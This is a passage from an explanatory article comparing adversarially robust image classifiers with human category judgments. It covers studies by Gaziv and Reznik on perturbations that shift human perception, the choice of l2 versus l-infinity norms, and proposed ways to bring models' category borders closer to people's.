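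Gaziv and colleagues also made changes much larger than the training budget, up to ten times larger for the network trained with a budget of 3, and people's judgments still shifted towards the new category. Robustness within the budget doesn't explain this. Adversarial training apparently teaches networks some features that people also use, and changing those features shifts both the network's and people's judgments towards the new category. Networks and people need to share only some features for this to happen, and could still draw the border between categories in different places.

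Gaziv and colleagues compared robust networks with ordinary ones and showed that the robust ones are much better at finding changes that affect people. Reznik and colleagues tested 21 networks, all of them robust, so their results don't show whether ordinary networks would have matched people even less often. Adversarial training could bring a network much closer to people and still leave a large gap, as the metamers also suggest.

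Part of the difference may come from the choice of norm. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained on $\ell_2$ changes, and found that networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. The $\ell_2$ network also did better than the $\ell_\infty$ one in the MNIST experiment. Reznik and colleagues tested only models developed for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and leave open whether other kinds of robust training would give the same result. The obvious next step is to run their experiment on ImageNet networks trained on $\ell_2$ changes.

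### Other ways to bring categories closer

Kriegeskorte, a co-author of the original controversial-stimuli paper, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong". He thinks people combine quick recognition from distinctive features with a richer mental model of what each category can look like. The success of ABS on MNIST fits this idea, but ABS reportedly doesn't scale even to CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each category look like, since this could guide their answers in regions where robust training gives no direct guidance. No one has tested whether this would bring the classifiers' category borders closer to people's on ImageNet.

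In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) propose training networks on the difficulties people meet every day, such as blur, noise and partly hidden objects. People may learn from frequent blur, for example, to rely on overall shape more than on fine texture.

Researchers can already test such models on Reznik and colleagues' 1,008 images, which are public along with people's answers. But the test would be easier for a new model than for the original four, because the search for images didn't target it. An equally hard test would need new images made to expose the new model's disagreements, and new people to judge them.
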